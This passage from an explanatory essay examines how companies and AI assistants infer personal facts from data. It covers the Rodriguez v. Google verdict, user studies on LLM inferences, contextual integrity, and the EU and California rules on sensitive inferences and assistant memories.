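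Google then asked Judge Richard Seeborg to throw out the verdict, and the users asked him for $2.36 billion of Google's profits and an order to stop the collection. He refused both sides' requests on 30 January 2026. According to Legal Newsline, he said the case was about deception rather than collecting the data. Google had since changed its notice to say that it might still track some activity, and he thought this was enough.

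His reasoning follows from the users' own claim that Google had broken a promise. But it also means a company can lose such a case and keep collecting the data, as long as it describes the collection accurately. People who turned the setting off because they did not want Google to have the data won the case but did not get what they had asked for.

Seeborg again refused to set the verdict aside in late August, and he awarded the users' lawyers $146.8 million in fees, according to Law360's *'Exemplary Performance' Earns Google Users' Attys $146.8M*. Google filed notice of an appeal on 21 September, according to MediaPost's *Google Appeals $425M Privacy Verdict* (2026). By March, interest had raised the judgment to $440.3 million. If the judgment is upheld on appeal and the fees come out of it, each of the 98 million people would get about $3.

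### Why permission to collect data is not permission to infer

The lawsuits were about data that Google collected after suggesting that it would not. A clearer notice can fix that problem, but an honest notice about inferences is much harder to write, because the company may not know what it will be able to infer. Someone who liked curly fries on Facebook in 2011 could not have known that researchers would later link this to intelligence. A forum post from the same year is more revealing now because language models can detect clues in it.

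Refusing permission may not help much either. If enough other people disclose a trait, a company can learn to predict it, as Kosinski did. It can then infer the trait for someone who didn't disclose it, if it has that person's likes or clicks.

Courts have begun to doubt that people understand even what data companies collect about them. In another case, users said Google had tracked them in its Chrome browser although they had not linked the browser to their accounts. The appeals court reasoned that an average user probably did not understand what data they were giving up, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google’s Trial Loss Shows Distaste of Complicated Privacy Terms*. An average user is even less likely to foresee what a company could conclude from that data.

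Wang and Feamster, with two colleagues at Google, tested this in June and July 2025 on 240 American adults. Each person read four short comments from SynthPAI, a collection of invented Reddit-style posts. For each comment, they rated how likely it was that a language model could infer each of eight facts about the writer, such as age, income and occupation. Only one of the eight could be inferred. In one case, it was that the writer drove a taxi. The comment said that turning 30 had been easy and that people, if anything, respected the writer more for "driving them around".

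On average, participants rated the right fact "likely" or "very likely" 48% of the time, compared with 40% for someone choosing at random among the five possible answers. Participants foresaw location most often (67%) and occupation least often (21%). About 14% of participants missed all four facts, close to the 13% expected from random answers.

The researchers also calculated a score that gave equal weight to spotting the inferable fact and to ruling out the other seven. Participants averaged 0.58, only slightly better than the 0.5 a person would score by answering "likely" to everything or "unlikely" to everything. The paper describes the average as 45% better than the 0.40 expected from guessing, which makes the result sound more impressive than it is.

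Participants then learned which fact the comment gave away and tried to hide it by rewriting the comment. Only 28% of their rewrites worked, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's. The researchers examined 124 of the participants' rewrites more closely, and many combined several methods.

| Method | Share of rewrites using it | Share of those that hid the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 60% | 37% |
| Deleting words | 33% | 63% |
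| Using a more general term | 19% | 67% |
| Making the text more ambiguous | 11% | 71% |
| Adding false or irrelevant details | 10% | 58% |

These success rates are higher than 28% because the researchers chose similar numbers of successful and unsuccessful rewrites where they could, but the comparison between methods is still useful. People mostly reworded the comment, which often left the clue in place. One participant changed "driving them around" to "when I gave them rides", and the model could still infer that the writer drove a taxi.

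The participants were reading invented comments by other people, and might be more careful with their own. But they also knew that the survey was about privacy, which should have made them more alert than people are in ordinary conversation. Most of them still could not block an inference after being told exactly what it was, and people agreeing to a privacy policy are not told that much.

### Which inferences people accept

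People may not mind an inference they did not foresee. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) asked 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to look at conclusions drawn from their own chats. The researchers' software extracted facts from each person's messages, then used a language model to draw conclusions that went beyond those facts. For instance, if someone asked for help with a sick note and mentioned finishing a job that evening, the model might conclude that they felt pressure to work while ill.

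Each person rated about 12 inferences, half of which they had picked themselves. The software picked the others because it classified them as especially sensitive. This produced 215 sets of ratings.

The participants were mostly curious rather than upset. Their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, and they considered 77% of the inferences accurate. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. One woman, on reading that she might be socially isolated, said, "Oh, my God, it knows." Participants were least comfortable with the 23 inferences they found both intrusive and surprising, which the researchers call the "creepy corner". Average comfort with these was 1.7, compared with 3.2 for the 12 that were intrusive but unsurprising. This supports the idea that people object partly to conclusions they didn't see coming.

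Mistakes also made people uncomfortable. One participant had pasted in a job advertisement, and ChatGPT treated a detail from it as a fact about the participant. Others agreed that an inference was correct but didn't see why ChatGPT needed it. One who used ChatGPT mainly for work saw no reason for it to remember anything about family.

The participants also rated how comfortable they would be with three uses of each inference. The table shows the averages out of 5.

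| Use | All inferences | About relationships | About interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI company improves future conversations | 3.75 | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| Advertisers show relevant ads | 2.58 | 2.09 | 2.89 |
| Other companies' tools act for the user | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.61 |

Each question changed both who used the inference and what they used it for, so the ratings can't show which change bothered people. This matters for ads in ChatGPT because OpenAI chooses the ads itself and does not give advertisers its users' chats, a combination the study did not cover.

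Participants wanted to correct wrong inferences, keep some accurate ones from being passed on, and have some expire after the task that prompted them. Several wanted to approve anything that left the platform. Monteiro and colleagues suggest showing people each new inference with the messages behind it, so that they can accept or reject it before the assistant uses it. Permission given this way would mean much more than a single switch. The researchers acknowledge that it would also be tiring. People who have to approve dozens of inferences a week may stop reading them.

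The study is too small to show how common these views are. The participants were mostly young and familiar with AI, and people who avoid ChatGPT for privacy reasons could not take part. The inferences came from the researchers' software, so they do not show what OpenAI concludes about anyone.

### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum has a theory that makes sense of these reactions. She set it out in a 2004 article and in her book *Privacy in Context* (2010), and calls it contextual integrity. On this view, information is not simply private or public. Privacy depends on whether information moves in a way that suits the setting it came from. Five things describe any such movement:

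- the person whom the information is about
- the sender
- the recipient
- the type of information
- the terms on which it moves, such as confidentiality, consent or a legal duty.

If a patient tells a doctor about a lump, few people would object to the doctor telling a specialist, even if nobody asked the patient to sign a form. If the doctor gave the same information to the patient's employer, the recipient and the terms of sharing would be wrong. Consent is only one of the possible terms, so signing a long policy doesn't automatically make a transfer appropriate.

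The theory is particularly useful for inferences, because an inference can change the type of information without any data seeming to be transferred. Target's customers expected the shop to know that they had bought lotion, but a probable pregnancy is a different type of information, and people normally choose when and with whom to share it. The theory also explains why somebody could reasonably accept Google holding their emails and location in 2010, yet object when software combines the two.

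It works less well where there are no settled expectations. A person may use ChatGPT as an editor, a doctor and a friend in one afternoon, and it isn't obvious which setting's rules should apply to the next conversation. Nissenbaum accepts that expectations can change, and that a new practice may be better than the old one if it serves the purpose of the setting. But people will disagree about whether it does. For example, a patient might consider a prediction from search records spying even if the hospital considers it better care.

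### The reply that users keep choosing personalisation

Defenders of personalisation can reasonably point out that people benefit from it and continue to use it. A map works better when it has the user's location, and billions of people use such services voluntarily. Monteiro's participants also tended to be more comfortable with inferences they found useful, with a correlation of 0.61. One said that if it saved time, "I can kind of put aside, like being a little creeped out".

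The argument is weaker as evidence that people agree to everything a service does. Someone who uses Google Maps prefers the whole package to having no map, but might not choose to have their searches for biscuits stored with their coordinates. People's choices also depend on the default. Location History was off by default, and the American government estimated that most account holders never turned it on. The 98 million people in *Rodriguez* kept using their phones while asking Google not to record their activity.

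Continued use is better evidence of permission when users can see the benefits and drawbacks. They can judge whether restaurant suggestions are worth sharing their location, but they can't take into account a higher price or a police request they never knew about.

### Sensitive inferences in European law

Under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, a company can sometimes process ordinary personal data without consent because it has a legitimate interest that outweighs the effect on the person. The rules are stricter for special-category data, such as health information, which a company generally can't process without explicit consent or another justification from a short list.

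The EU's stricter rules for special-category data also cover information that reveals a sensitive fact only after comparison or deduction. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this in August 2022, in case C-184/20. Lithuania required people in certain public posts to declare their interests, including the name of their spouse or partner, and an ethics commission published part of each declaration online. The head of an organisation that received public money refused to file one. The Court held that publishing a partner's name could indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation, so it counted as processing special-category data. A company might make a similar argument to the one the Court rejected, that it never collected sensitive data, only harmless facts from which someone could infer it.

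Two later rulings extended this reasoning to companies. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court said that records of visits to certain websites and apps could be special-category data, even if the information they revealed was incorrect or Meta was not trying to find it out. In 2024 the Court held that orders for non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy were health data, even though a customer might have been buying for someone else.

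These rulings fit the evidence on inference well. A wrong guess that somebody is gay or Muslim can hurt them as much as a right one. But almost any detailed record could reveal something sensitive if analysed hard enough. A Location History with a weekly visit to a mosque would probably qualify. It is less clear whether a recommender's embedding, which is a list of numbers, does if nobody has tried to predict religion from it. The Court's cases involved names, website visits and medicine orders, which people can read and understand. Applying the strict rules to every embedding would make most personalisation illegal without explicit consent. Some people would welcome that, but lawmakers probably did not intend it.

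### The right to see what a company has inferred

People can request a copy of their personal data under the GDPR, and that data can include judgements about them. In a 2017 ruling under the earlier law, the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a trainee accountant's paper were the trainee's personal data. By the same logic, a stored note that a user is probably vegetarian is that user's personal data, even if they never said so.

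A copy of the data is of little use to someone who can't understand it. In February 2025 the Court ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a phone contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. This right applies only to automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, so it probably doesn't help someone who wants to know why an app recommends videos about wigs.

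People can also take some of their data to a competing service in a reusable format. This right covers only data they have provided, which European regulators take to include records of their activity but not the company's inferences about them. A user might therefore be able to see an inference but not transfer it.

The California Consumer Privacy Act explicitly counts inferences as personal information if a business draws them from other personal information to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, behaviour or attitudes. In March 2022 the state's attorney general published an opinion that businesses must disclose such inferences to people who ask for their data, even if they made the inferences themselves from public records. Businesses do not have to reveal their methods, which may be trade secrets.

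The right to delete is narrower. It covers information that a business collected from the person, so a company may be able to argue that it can keep its own conclusions about them. Someone who learns that a shop considers them likely to be pregnant could have their purchase records deleted without being sure that the prediction was deleted too.

### The EU's proposed changes

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. A leaked draft would have limited the strict protection to data that directly reveals a sensitive fact, largely reversing the ruling on the Lithuanian declarations. The Commission dropped this change before publishing the proposal.

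Several of the remaining changes could still affect inferences:

- Information would not count as personal data for an organisation that has no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if another organisation could do so.
- Companies could rely on a legitimate interest to develop and run AI systems, subject to safeguards and a right to object.
- They could keep some leftover special-category data in an AI system if they had tried to avoid collecting it and removing it would take disproportionate effort.
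- They could refuse requests for copies of data from people who were abusing that right for purposes other than protecting their data.

The Commission presented these changes as a way to simplify the rules. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers not to adopt the new definition of personal data, which they thought would weaken protection. Their concern is reasonable, because researchers have often identified people in supposedly anonymous records. The existing rules apply unless and until the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a new text, and either can amend the proposal.

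### Where the rules reach assistant memories

A saved note such as "User likes Nirvana" is clearly personal data in Europe, because it is linked to a person's account. Participants in Dash and colleagues' study obtained their notes by using their right to a copy of their data. In California, a note that an assistant inferred and saved to build a profile of the user fits the legal definition of an inference. The law is less clear in several other situations.

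Someone who types that they take an antidepressant has chosen to tell the assistant. Explicit consent to using that fact in later answers requires a clear statement agreeing to that specific use. A company could argue that the user agreed by leaving memory on, but ChatGPT made nearly all the saves in Dash and colleagues' study without being asked. Asking permission first, as Anthropic does with its setting for sensitive topics, is much easier to defend.

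Users may also reveal facts about other people, for example by asking how to help a friend with depression. The friend has not agreed to this and may never find out. The GDPR exempts what people do with data in their private lives, but not the company that stores the information about the friend. Collecting information "about your friends", as Schmidt put it, is therefore a legal problem as well as an ethical one.

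Gemini can read a hotel booking and a doctor's email, infer that someone is travelling for treatment, and use that conclusion in a single answer. European law covers this use of the data, however brief. But if Google keeps no record of the conclusion, a user who asks for a copy of their data won't see it. California's definition of personal information covers an inference only if it helps create a profile, and a company could argue that a passing guess doesn't help create one.

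If a company trains a model on people's chats, some of the chats' contents may be stored in the model's parameters. Since 2025, California law has stated that personal information can exist in an AI system capable of outputting it. European regulators said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and must be assessed case by case. Neither position sets out how a user could have a sentence about their health removed from a trained model.
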